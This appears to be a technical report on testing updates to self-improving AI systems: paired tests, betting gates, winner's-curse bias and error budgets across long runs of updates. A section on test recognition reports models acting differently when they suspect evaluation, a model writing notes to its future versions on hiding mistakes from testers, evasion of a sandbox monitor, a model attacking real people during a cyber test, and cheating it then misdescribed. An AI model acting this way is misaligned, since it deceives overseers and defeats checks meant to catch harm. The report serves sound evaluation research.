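Zweiger and colleagues suggest that SEAL's model could write its own test questions. This is fairly sensible, because the model would see the passage when writing the questions, while the updated model has to answer them from memory. The researchers also chose passages that the model understands when it can see them but fails to recall later. For material that simple, most of the answers the model wrote for its own test would probably be correct.

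A model that writes its own test can still score well on facts it has misread. Suppose a passage contains 20 facts and the model misreads two. It trains on 18 true statements and two false ones, then writes a question and answer for each. If the updated model remembers everything, it scores 100% on its own test, but would score 90% with a correct answer key. An update that corrected the two mistakes would score only 90% on the self-written test, so a greedy gate would select the version with the mistakes.

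Self-written questions could also become too easy. If SEAL's reward training covered the questions as well as the self-edits, the model could earn more reward by asking only about points its self-edit covered, or about things it knew before reading the passage. A developer can filter out questions that the incumbent already answers correctly. It is harder to notice when the model never asks about an important part of the passage, because someone else has to read the passage to check.

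Zweiger and colleagues mention several self-training methods that replace the answer key with a majority vote. The model attempts a problem many times, and its most common answer is treated as correct. Suppose a problem has two possible answers and the model makes 15 independent attempts. If it is right on 60% of attempts on average, the majority is right 79% of the time, so training on the vote should help. If it is right on only 40%, the majority is right 21% of the time, and training reinforces the wrong answer. The model's answers agree more after training in both cases, so a gate that scored updates by agreement would accept both.

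Letting a model grade itself can make sense because judging an answer is often easier than producing one. A model may recognise a good proof that it could not have written. Zweiger and colleagues accept this but argue that any such method is limited by how well the model can currently judge. Hong's finding that models overrate their own work suggests that their judgement can also be biased. Models' accounts of their own conduct are unreliable too. Help Net Security reports that when AISI asked models about runs in which they had cheated, they described what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

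If a grader adds three points to the scores of both the incumbent and the updated model, the comparison between them doesn't change, so a steady bias like this would do little harm to a gate. But a grader that favours text resembling its own will give a larger bonus to an update that moves the model's style closer to the grader's. If the updated model does the grading, any preference for its own output counts directly in favour of accepting the update.

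A related danger is that a model can control what its later versions read. During its training, GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly added instructions for its future versions on how to conceal mistakes from testers, according to Engadget. In a system that edits its own instructions, adding such a note would be an update. It could also raise the scores of every later version, because testers would find fewer of their mistakes.

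The best defence, where possible, is deterministic grading, in which a fixed program marks the answer. SEAL's visual puzzles are graded this way, by checking whether the output grid matches the solution. A model cannot raise its score by appealing to the program's preferences, because it has none. But mistakes in the answer key will still produce wrong marks, and the program cannot judge whether a legal memo is persuasive.

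For open-ended work, the developer needs a separate grader that stays the same across a run of updates and isn't shown which version wrote each answer. Giving it a reference answer, as SEAL does, makes grading much simpler. Even then, models trained on similar text may misread a passage in the same way, and repeated updates can fit the model to the preferences of a grader that never changes. A person can check for shared misreadings by reading a random sample of the questions and answers. If 100 pairs contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3%.

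### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently in a test because it has recognised it as one. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Cursor's Composer 2, describes this in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. The model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, he says, and it then tries tricks that it has learned will bring a better reward there. Cursor therefore makes its simulated environments resemble a user's computer as closely as it can. (It also trains on live use, which produces reward hacks of its own.)

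*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of cases. Considering this possibility doesn't necessarily affect what the model does. Anthropic tried to measure the effect by having an investigator inspect the model's internal activity and a judge score each transcript. The judge connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema criticises Anthropic for not saying whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

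In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to act covertly, for example by lying or withholding information. Such actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% of cases for OpenAI's o3 model. But covert actions increased when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the models' written reasoning, and decreased when they added such thoughts. The models may therefore have improved partly because they recognised the test, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*.

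Models can also score lower in a test than in real use. A study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published in November 2026, compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, Infobae reports. The models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Their beliefs about the test's purpose mattered most. When they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. When they took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions, they succeeded in only 22.8%, perhaps because they treated genuine warnings as attacks. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, but this is unlikely to fully explain such large gaps.

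Since the effect can go either way, a developer can't simply subtract a fixed amount from every test score. The effect on a gate is easiest to see with a formula. If a model recognises a share $r$ of the test cases, succeeds at rate $a$ on those and at rate $b$ on the others, its score is

$$s = ra + (1 - r)b.$$

Suppose $a$ is 95% and $b$ is 85%. An update that raises $r$ from 40% to 60% and changes nothing else lifts the score from 89% to 91%. Users get no benefit, because the model is no better when it does not recognise a situation as a test. Recognition would not affect the comparison between versions if $r$, $a$ and $b$ all stayed the same, but self-adapting models train on test results, so they have unusually many chances to learn what a test looks like.

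A gate should count bad behaviour as a full failure even when the model thought nothing was at stake. AISI investigated a security incident in July 2026 in which Claude Mythos 5, during a cybersecurity test, attempted to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

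The most common defence is to build tests from real use. Anthropic bases some scenarios on transcripts from inside the company and runs them on realistic infrastructure, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. This works best for single questions, because the updated model receives exactly what a user typed. Longer tasks are harder, because once the updated model acts differently from the original, the transcript no longer shows what would have happened next, and software has to simulate the replies from files, websites and tools. OpenAI has found that inconsistencies in those replies can reveal to the model that it is being tested. It also warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Such a gate set therefore needs to be rebuilt regularly, even if users' work stays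 the same.

Reading the model's reasoning can show whether it suspected a test, but this is becoming less reliable. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, in AISI's December tests GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models had managed only six-minute problems. A model that can do that much reasoning without writing it down could also recognise a test without mentioning it.

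A monitor that sees only the model's actions also has limits. AISI told models to try to leave a simulated sandbox while such a monitor watched. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which made up 64% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complex steps.

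A developer can avoid guessing whether the model recognises the test by repeating Hsu and Arnesen's comparison after every few accepted updates, using the same grader to score each version on the gate set and on similar cases from actual use. A steady gap between the two scores is tolerable because it affects the incumbent and the update alike. If the gap changes between versions, some of the gain measured on the gate set may exist only in the test.

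## Testing a single update against chance

If a developer tested the incumbent against an exact copy of itself, one of the two would usually score higher by chance. A greedy gate would install the copy whenever it scored higher. To avoid this, the developer needs to know how large a lead chance alone can produce.

### Why a score moves when nothing has improved

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes two sources of chance variation in a score. Data noise comes from the choice of problems. A different set of 500 maths problems would include a few more, or a few fewer, that suit the model. Prediction noise comes from the model's answers, because it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Repeating a test on the same problems shows only the prediction noise. Even if each of two models always gave the same answer to a given problem, one could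 still score higher because the problems happened to suit it.

Prediction noise alone can be large. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, changing nothing between runs. Each agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. One agent built on the model Qwen3-32B scored from 21.4% to 26.4%, so a developer who ran it once before and once after an update that had no effect could have reported a gain of five points.

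Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, didn't solve the problem. At a temperature of zero, a model should always pick the most likely word, but small rounding differences in the computation still change some choices. One changed word early in a task can lead an agent to a different solution. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) switched between pass and fail when the same model attempted them twice at temperature zero.

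In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. On a true-or-false test, the model would then always get right a question it used to get right 60% of the time, and always get wrong one it used to get right 40% of the time. This turns prediction noise into data noise, which repeated answers cannot average away. It also tests the model at a setting its users may not have.

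Some agents' scores vary much less between runs. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra got the same score in all five runs on 48 of 50 computer-use tasks. Variation on single tasks also partly cancels out in the total. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents try to make programs run faster, an agent's reward on the same task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average between runs, but its overall score varied by only 0.6 to 3.9. The noise differs so much between gates that a developer should measure it by running the incumbent against itself a few times.

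### Giving both versions the same problems

The standard error measures how far a score typically lands from the value it would have with unlimited problems. For a model that solves a share $p$ of $n$ problems, with one answer each, it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 74% on 500 problems, that is 2.0 points. If the updated model were tested on a different set of 500 problems, the two errors would combine, and the difference between the scores would have a standard error of 2.8 points.

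A paired test gives both versions the same problems, so neither can benefit from an easier set. Each problem counts as a win if only the updated model solves it, a loss if only the incumbent does, and a tie if they agree. With $w$ wins and $\ell$ losses, the difference in score $\bar d$ and its standard error are

$$\bar d = \frac{w-\ell}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{q-\bar d^{\,2}}{n}}, \qquad q = \frac{w+\ell}{n}.$$

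The standard error depends almost entirely on $q$, the share of problems on which the versions disagree. If they disagree on 10% of 500 problems, the standard error is about 1.4 points, which is half the unpaired figure and requires no additional problems.

Averaging several answers to each problem helps further, because it reduces prediction noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang puts the standard error for a typical pair of models at 6 points without pairing, 4 with pairing, and 1 to 2 with pairing and averaging. Wang also finds that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in a paired test, so extra answers are often worth collecting.

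These formulas assume that the problems are independent, which often isn't true. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, where allowing for the shared passages triples the standard error. SEAL's questions are grouped by passage in the same way. A self-edit that covers a passage well improves the answers to all the questions about it, so the results carry less information than results from the same number of independent questions would. Several answers to the same problem aren't independent either, so a developer should average them before calculating the standard error.

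### How many problems a small gain needs

A developer can work out the size of a gate set in advance. Suppose the gate should accept a useless update at most 5% of the time and a truly better one 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power. For a true gain $\delta$, the number of problems is

$$n = (z_{\alpha}+z_{\beta})^2\,\frac{q-\delta^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $z_{\alpha} = 1.645$ corresponds to the 5% and $z_{\beta} = 0.842$ to the 80%. With 10% disagreement and a gain of one point, $n = 6.18 \times 0.0999/0.0001$, or about 6,200 problems.

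| True gain | 5% disagreement | 10% disagreement | 20% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 12,400 | 24,700 | 49,500 |
| 1 point | 3,100 | 6,200 | 12,400 |
| 2 points | 770 | 1,500 | 3,100 |
| 5 points | 120 | 240 | 490 |

Halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of problems needed. The 10% is also optimistic for many agents, since the results of the model in *WatchPoint* differed between runs on 11.5% of tasks even without an update. Miller's version of the formula is two-sided, so it also tests whether the new model is worse, and it would require about 7,800 problems in the same case. A gate can use the one-sided version because it rejects an update whether the new model is worse or just no better.

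Few gate sets are this large. With 500 problems and 10% disagreement, the smallest gain a test would detect 80% of the time is 3.5 points. Taking more answers per problem can partly make up for a small set. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, taking ten answers per question instead of one cuts the smallest detectable gain from 13.2 points to 7.5. But with many candidates, the number of answers needed soon becomes impractical. Testing all 250 self-edits in a round of SEAL on 6,200 problems each would take more than 1.5 million answers.

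### How often a greedy gate is wrong

*Masked Erosion* (2026) gives the greedy gate's error rate when the two versions are identical. If $\pi$ is the chance that their total scores tie, the gate accepts the new version with probability $(1-\pi)/2$, since either version is equally likely to lead. With 500 problems and a 10% disagreement rate, the chance of a tie is about 6%, so the gate accepts about 47% of updates that do nothing. A simplified form of Self-Harness's stricter rule, with only one evaluation, still accepts an identical version up to a third of the time.

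The next table compares a greedy gate with a paired test at the 5% level, again with 500 problems and 10% disagreement.

| True effect of the update | Greedy gate accepts | Paired test accepts |
|---|---|---|
| One point worse | 22% | 1% |
| None | 47% | 5% |
| One point better | 74% | 17% |

The test stops nearly all the harmful updates but also rejects five out of six good ones. Which gate does better depends on how many of the proposals are good. Suppose 20 of every 100 proposals make the model one point better and the other 80 make it one point worse. The greedy gate then accepts about 15 good updates and 17 bad ones, while the test accepts three or four good ones and about one bad one. If half the proposals are good, the greedy gate accepts 37 good updates and 11 bad ones, while the test accepts about nine good ones and almost no bad ones. In that case the greedy gate does better, because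 its extra good updates outweigh its bad ones.

Proposals are often worse than that. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the instruction they were meant to replace. Hu and Tang also derive the best threshold for a single decision. If the true effects of proposals are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and the test has standard error $e$, the gate should accept a measured gain above

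$$\tau = -\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}.$$

A greedy gate uses a threshold of zero, which is right only if proposals do neither good nor harm on average. If the average proposal lowers the score by one point, $s$ is also one point and $e$ is 1.4, the threshold should be about two points. A fixed 5% level does not depend on $\mu$ or $s$. To estimate them, a developer has to measure a sample of proposals on a much larger set of problems, which is worth doing if the gate will be used for hundreds of similar decisions.

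### Testing by betting

When the old and updated models disagree on only a few items, it is easier to count the updated model's wins and losses than to use a standard error. If the updated model is no better, each disagreement is like a toss of a fair coin. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison, called the exact McNemar test, as its gate for updates. An update with five wins and three losses fails, because a fair coin does at least that well 36% of the time. An update with eight wins and no losses passes, because a fair coin does that only 0.4% of the time.

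Such a test is valid only if the developer decides in advance how many problems to run. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes teams instead watching a dashboard and releasing the system when the number looks good enough. Each extra check increases the chance that a useless update passes by luck. If a developer ran the McNemar test after each disagreement and stopped at the first p-value below 5%, a useless update would have an 8% chance of acceptance by the thirteenth disagreement, and the chance would keep rising.

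*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) solves this with a betting game. The gate runs both versions on one problem at a time and ignores ties. It starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets half its current wealth on the updated version winning each disagreement. A win multiplies its wealth by 1.5, and a loss by 0.5. If the wealth reaches 20, the gate accepts the update and stops. If the problems run out first, it rejects the update.

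Eight straight wins are enough to pass the gate, since $1.5^8 \approx 25.6$, while seven give only 17.1. With one loss, an update needs ten wins to pass, and with two losses it needs eleven, since $1.5^{11} \times 0.5^2 \approx 21.6$.

The gate can stop early because the game is fair when the update is useless. A win and a loss are then equally likely, so the average wealth after a bet is $\tfrac12(1.5)+\tfrac12(0.5) = 1$ times the wealth before it. If the wealth reached 20 in more than one game out of twenty, a gambler who started with 1 and always stopped at 20 would finish with more than 1 on average. That is impossible in a fair game where wealth can't fall below zero. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%, however often anyone checks, a result called Ville's inequality. If the update is harmful, the odds are worse than fair and the chance is lower still.

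PACE misses small gains. It bets half its wealth each time, so the wealth grows in the long run only if wins make up more than 63% of disagreements. A one-point gain with disagreement on 10% of problems means only 55% wins, so the wealth tends to shrink, and a larger gate set doesn't help. Betting a tenth would work much better here, but the gate would then need about 6,000 problems on average, almost as many as the fixed test. Betting saves a lot of work only when an update is much better.

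### What the PACE experiments found

ZayxShawn tested the gate on small Qwen2.5 models solving school maths problems. Another model proposed changes to their instructions. The gate set had 40 problems, and a separate audit set of 120 was only for checking the gate's decisions. In the main experiment, the starting instructions included one harmful line that a proposal could remove, so each run offered exactly one large improvement.

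Over five runs with different random seeds, the greedy gate accepted an average of 3.4 updates per run for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 42% of them were false acceptances. For the 3-billion-parameter model, it accepted an average of 3.0 per run, and 30% were false. PACE accepted one update per run, which was always the real improvement. It also used about 18% fewer evaluations because it could stop early.

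Avoiding false acceptances didn't always make the final model better. The smaller model gained 57 points with either gate. The larger one gained 74 points with PACE and 54 with the greedy gate, but the greedy results had a standard deviation of 30 points between runs, so ZayxShawn treats PACE's benefit as greater reliability rather than a higher average.

An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems also accepted only the real improvement and gained just as much. The gain therefore came mostly from pairing and a strict threshold, while the betting mainly reduced the number of evaluations. The planted improvement was also unusually easy to detect. PACE needs at least eight more wins than losses, so an update tested on 40 problems must show a measured gain of at least 20 points to pass. When ZayxShawn planted a milder fault worth about 18 points, PACE's average gain fell to 14, while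 the greedy gate gained the full 18 but had 17% false acceptances.

The audit labels also contain some noise. With 10% disagreement, a comparison on 120 problems has a standard error of almost three points, so the audit may have counted some small real gains as false acceptances and missed some actual false acceptances. The 5% guarantee covers only a single decision, so false acceptances can accumulate over many rounds.

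### A model that tests its own edits

Fan and colleagues let a larger model, with 27 billion parameters, run up to 20 tests on itself in each session. Many of these tests compared its edited and unedited versions on the same problems with the same random seeds. Before the model decided whether to submit or withdraw, an outside check used 256 reserved problems, with two answers to each.

In three of the five sessions that ended in withdrawal, no edit had passed the model's own tests. In the other two, the check showed a gain of 0.2 points with a standard error of 1.2, and the model withdrew an edit that a greedy gate would have accepted. Fan and colleagues then tested the three submitted edits on 490 new problems, with eight answers per problem.

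| Session | Gain in the check (standard error) | Gain on 490 new problems (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 points (1.2) | 0.5 points (−0.9 to 1.9) |
| 2 | 6.6 points (1.5) | 4.0 points (2.3 to 5.7) |
| 8 | 2.5 points (1.2) | 6.6 points (5.0 to 8.1) |

Session 8's gain is about eight standard errors above zero. The researchers had planned two looks at the data so that they could stop early, and required a probability below 2.94% at each look instead of 5% at a single look. The result met the stricter threshold at the first look. Session 1's edit passed the check with a gain of only two standard errors, but it did no better on new problems than chance could explain.

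The check predicted poorly which edit would do best in the final test. Sessions 1 and 8 scored the same in the check but very differently in the final test, and a gate that kept the edit with the highest check score would have chosen session 2's. Chance probably explains only part of this mismatch. The check cut answers off at 4,096 tokens and the final test at 16,384, so they measured somewhat different things.

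Every session started from the original weights, so the edits don't build on one another. The differences of 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points are each measured against the original model. Fan and colleagues show the accuracy of the model in use rising over the eight sessions, because each submitted edit replaced the previous one. But they did not require a new edit to beat the one it replaced. If sessions 2 and 8 had come in the opposite order, the same rule would have lowered accuracy from 63.8% to 61.3%.

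An edit from an earlier version of the experiment shows why the problems in a test need to be new. On 39 practice problems, it improved the results on 12 and worsened them on two, a gain of 7.3 points. Twelve wins and two losses would take PACE's wealth to 32, well above the threshold. On the 490 new problems, the same edit gained only 1.1 points. The model had used the practice problems to find the edit, so the coin was no longer fair. (These tests also had the shorter token limit.)

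### Picking the best of several candidates

Many systems test several candidates at once and keep the one with the highest score, which makes false acceptances much more likely. Suppose a gate compares the incumbent with eight updates that are no better or worse than it. Each of the nine versions has the same chance of scoring highest, so if exact ties are rare, a greedy gate accepts a useless update eight times in nine (89%), compared with about half the time for a single candidate.

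The winner's score is also too high on average. Selection favours candidates that were lucky in this test, just as it favours those that exploit a benchmark's lasting flaws, but luck disappears when someone tests the winner again. For $K$ equally good candidates, Hu and Tang's model puts the average overstatement at

$$\kappa_K\, e_\eta,$$

where $\kappa_K$ is again the average of the largest of $K$ standard normal draws (1.42 for eight). The other factor, $e_\eta$, is the part of the standard error that differs between candidates. It leaves out the incumbent's own luck, which raises or lowers every candidate's gain by the same amount. If the candidates really do differ in quality, the overstatement is smaller relative to the measured lead, because some of that lead is real.

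Hu and Tang compared their model's predictions with the results of 72 updates that a greedy gate had accepted in the first round, after choosing among up to four rewrites. With 16 problems in the gate set, the measured gain exceeded the gain on new problems by an average of 9.1 points (9.0 predicted). The gap was 3.2 points with 64 problems (3.8 predicted) and 0.1 with 256 (1.3 predicted). The predictions were several points off for some individual tasks, so the model is better at estimating the typical bias than the bias in a particular case.

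The problem remains if the gate applies a statistical test only to the winner. Hu and Tang point out that the guarantees of the McNemar test and PACE hold for one candidate chosen in advance, not for the luckiest of several. One remedy is to divide the 5% error limit by the number of candidates. With eight candidates, PACE's threshold rises from 20 to 160, and an update needs 13 straight wins to pass instead of eight. The other is to choose the winner on one set of problems and test it on another, which requires more problems but gives an unbiased estimate of the gain.

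### What an accepted gain of 0.10 points can mean

SelfWrite, Zhang and Li's system, picks the best of eight candidates without using either remedy. The winning edits raised the gate-set score by 1.20, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.70 points in the first four generations, and no candidate in the fifth improved it. The total gain was 2.50 points on the gate set and 1.45 points on the test set.

Judging these gains requires their standard errors. SelfWrite calculates a 95% interval for every candidate and shows it to the model in later generations, but Zhang and Li publish none of them. Two of their other figures allow a rough estimate. On the test set, the original model got 76.30% of its answers right, and it solved 82.60% of the problems at least once in four attempts. The figures are close because the model solves most problems either every time or never. If the chance of solving a problem follows a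 beta distribution that matches both figures, prediction noise alone gives the difference between two versions a standard error of about 0.6 points. The true figure is higher if an edit changes which problems the model can solve. Fan and colleagues found standard errors of 0.7 to 0.9 points in a similar experiment with twice as many answers per problem.

SelfWrite uses the same random seed for every version, but this doesn't remove the noise, because once an edit changes one word of an answer, the same random numbers lead to different text.

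The test-set gain of 1.45 points has a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 2.6 if the standard error is 0.6, but the interval includes zero if the standard error is 0.9. The edits probably did improve the model, but the evidence is much weaker than for Fan and colleagues' best edit.

Selection can explain the larger gain on the gate set. Half of the variance comes from the incumbent's answers, which leaves about 0.42 points of error specific to each candidate. Over five generations the gate scored up to 40 candidates. If none of them had any effect, the highest score would still beat the original model's by about $2.16 \times 0.42 = 0.9$ points on average. The gap between the gate-set and test-set gains was 1.05 points. This agreement supports the explanation but is not conclusive, because the gap has a standard error of at least 0.8 points.

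The same calculation helps to interpret the edit that gained 0.10 points. On its own, the edit's true effect could be anywhere from about 1.1 points worse to 1.3 points better. But it was also the best of eight, and the best of eight edits that did nothing would gain $1.42 \times 0.42 = 0.6$ points on average. The most likely explanations for the smaller gain are that most of that generation's edits were slightly harmful, or that the incumbent's score was partly luck, since it had won two earlier selections on the same problems.

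Enlarging the gate set wouldn't be a practical way to settle the question. Detecting a true gain of 0.1 points with 80% power would take about 110,000 problems with four answers each, even if prediction noise were the only noise, and SelfWrite's entire pool contains 14,738 problems.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a rule that would have rejected this edit. It accepts an update only if the lower end of the confidence interval for the gain exceeds the smallest gain the developer considers worth having. For the 0.10-point edit, the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval is about −0.9 points, even before correcting for the fact that it was the best of eight. Users would have lost almost nothing if the edit had been rejected, and if it did produce a small real gain, the developer could still have tested it later in combination with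 others.

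## Controlling errors over a long run of updates

A gate that accepts a worthless update only 5% of the time can still accept several over a long run, because a self-adapting model may be updated hundreds of times. If the gate tests 100 worthless updates independently, it accepts five on average, and the chance that it accepts at least one is $1-0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%. That chance is already above 50% after 14 worthless updates.

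Even when some proposed updates are good, many of the accepted ones can be worthless, because the test misses most small gains. With 500 problems and 10% disagreement between versions, it accepts only 17% of updates that are one point better. If 20 of 100 proposals are one point better and the other 80 do nothing, the test accepts three or four good updates and four worthless ones on average. Roughly half of the accepted updates are then worthless, even though each test has only a 5% chance of accepting an update that does nothing.

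### When proposals learn from the gate set

The calculation above assumes that the gate set did not influence the proposals. In most self-adapting systems, including SelfWrite, it does influence them, because the model uses the gate scores of its earlier updates to write the next ones.

Total scores alone can leak a lot of information about a test's answers. Suppose someone fills in 100 answer sheets for 500 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, and learns only each sheet's total. They keep the sheets that scored above 50% and combine them by majority vote on each question. The combined sheet scores about 60% on those 500 questions, or about 69% if they started with 400 sheets, but the same method would still score about 50% on new questions. Even the 60% score is more than four standard errors above chance, so an ordinary significance test on the same 500 questions would count it as a real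 improvement.

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) describes the general problem, which arises whenever an analyst chooses a new hypothesis after seeing earlier results on the same data. A follow-up, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), proposes a reusable holdout. The analyst can use the training data freely but can query the reserved data only through an algorithm that limits what the answers reveal. However, according to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses that a reusable holdout can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size.

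Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied the same problem in machine learning competitions, where teams that submit repeatedly can begin to fit their entries to the hidden data used to score them. Organisers had relied on rules of thumb such as rounding scores and limiting how often a team could submit. Blum and Hardt's algorithm instead shows a team a new score only when it clearly beats that team's previous best.

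A gate can apply the same idea by telling the model only whether it accepted each update. If a run lasts at most 100 rounds and stops after five acceptances, about 79 million sequences of decisions could precede a test, so these decisions can lead the model to at most 79 million different candidates. Dividing the 5% error limit by 79 million protects against anything the model could do with the decisions. The evidence required grows only with the logarithm of that number, so detecting a one-point gain takes about 48,000 problems instead of 6,200. The protection fails if the model ever sees the problems.

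### Three guarantees for a run

PACE, the betting test, limits the chance of accepting a given worthless update. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits the chance of even one false acceptance in the whole run. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, propose a gate called TRUST, which limits the average share of accepted updates that are harmful.

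| Gate | What it limits | If all 100 proposals are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| PACE, at 5% | The chance of accepting each worthless update | Up to five acceptances on average |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, at 5% | The chance of any false acceptance in the run | No acceptances in at least 95% of runs |
| TRUST, at 30% | The average share of acceptances that are harmful | No acceptances in at least 70% of runs |

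The right choice depends mainly on how much harm a mistake would do. Limiting the chance of even one false acceptance makes sense if a single bad update could do lasting damage. If the developer can easily restore an earlier version, it may be reasonable to tolerate a few bad updates among many good ones in exchange for faster progress.

### Limiting any false acceptance

Where the original Gödel machine needed a proof, Wu and colleagues use a statistical test, and they give the whole run an error budget $\delta$. The limit for the $k$-th test is

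$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}.$$

These limits add up to no more than $\delta$ however long the run lasts, so the chance of at least one false acceptance is also at most $\delta$. If $\delta$ is 5%, the limit is 2.5% for the first test, 0.045% for the tenth and about 0.0005% for the hundredth. In PACE's betting game, an update needs eight straight wins to pass. Under these limits, it would need 10 in the first test, 19 in the tenth and 31 in the hundredth.

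The guarantee also requires that a rejected update use up its share of the budget, just as an accepted one does, and that restarting the software not reset the count. The final test must use new observations, drawn after the candidate is fixed. The model must not have access to the evaluator, its data or the budget record.

Wu and colleagues first tried the method on a small program that integrates mathematical functions and can change how finely it divides them. They ran 2,000 trials of 40 proposals each. A gate that used only a quick screen of eight problems made at least one false acceptance in 76.5% of trials. The Statistical Gödel Machine made none, and the program's final success rate was slightly higher (77.7% versus 75.8%), but it used 8.9 times as many evaluations as the screen alone. An ordinary 5% limit on each update, applied after the same screen, also made no errors and used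 slightly fewer evaluations than the Statistical Gödel Machine. The benefit in this experiment therefore came from testing updates properly, and the error budget for the whole run added no further benefit.

In simulations with many small and zero effects, the budget reduced errors from 3–4% of runs to about 0.2%. Nearly all the errors it prevented were acceptances of updates with no effect, but it also rejected good updates. When the best available updates were small, the final gain was 0.03 on the simulation's scale, compared with 0.12 under a 5% limit per update. One of these small updates passed 28.7% of the time at a 5% limit, but only 4.6% of the time at the tenth test's limit. The betting rule was poorly suited to such small gains, but even the best possible test with the same 512 observations would have passed them only 14.6% of the time at the tenth test's limit.

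Wu and colleagues also ran the full procedure on an image classifier. The first update beat the incumbent on 3,941 of 25,000 draws from a pool of images and lost on 954, so the gate accepted it. The next update had gained 0.43 points on the development images, but it won on 401 draws and lost on 405, so the gate rejected it. On separate images, the rejected version was only 0.04 points better than the incumbent, so rejecting it gave up almost no improvement. Two tests can show that the procedure works in practice, but they are too few to show how often it errs over a long run. In a longer run, the same group adopted two of 40 proposed updates, but they now treat that run as exploratory because the surviving records don't establish that the two updates passed a valid test.

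Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds this kind of gate into a larger agent whose base model stays frozen. "Anytime-valid" means the error limit holds however often someone checks the results, as it does in PACE. For each round, the system records its decision and how much of the error budget it used, so a person can audit the run later. On 52 programming tasks, the complete system solved four more than a control version with one base model and five more with another. These were single runs, and Sengupta left out the gate for harness edits because it took too long, so the results are not evidence that the gate works.

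### TRUST's error budget

TRUST applies to edits of an agent's instructions, memory, workflow and choice of context, and leaves the model's weights alone. In the main experiments, its budget was 0.30, which allows an average of up to 30% of accepted updates to be harmful. By default, each round gets an equal share of what remains. The error limit for the round is that share multiplied by one more than the number of updates accepted so far:

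$$\alpha_t = \rho_t B_t (R_{t-1}+1), \qquad B_{t+1} = B_t - \rho_t B_t,$$

where $B_t$ is the remaining budget, $\rho_t$ the fraction to spend and $R_{t-1}$ the number of earlier acceptances. (TRUST also caps the error limit, which doesn't matter here.) An update passes if its betting wealth reaches $1/\alpha_t$. A language model can raise or lower $\rho_t$ before the test if a proposal looks promising or risky.

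The start of a 30-round run might look like this, with invented decisions. In round 5, the language model doubles the share.

| Round | Accepted before | Budget before | Spent | Error limit | Wealth needed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 1% | 100 | Reject |
| 2 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 1% | 100 | Accept |
| 3 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 2% | 50 | Accept |
| 4 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 3% | 33 | Reject |
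| 5 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 6% | 17 | Accept |
| 6 | 3 | 0.24 | 0.0096 | 3.8% | 26 | |

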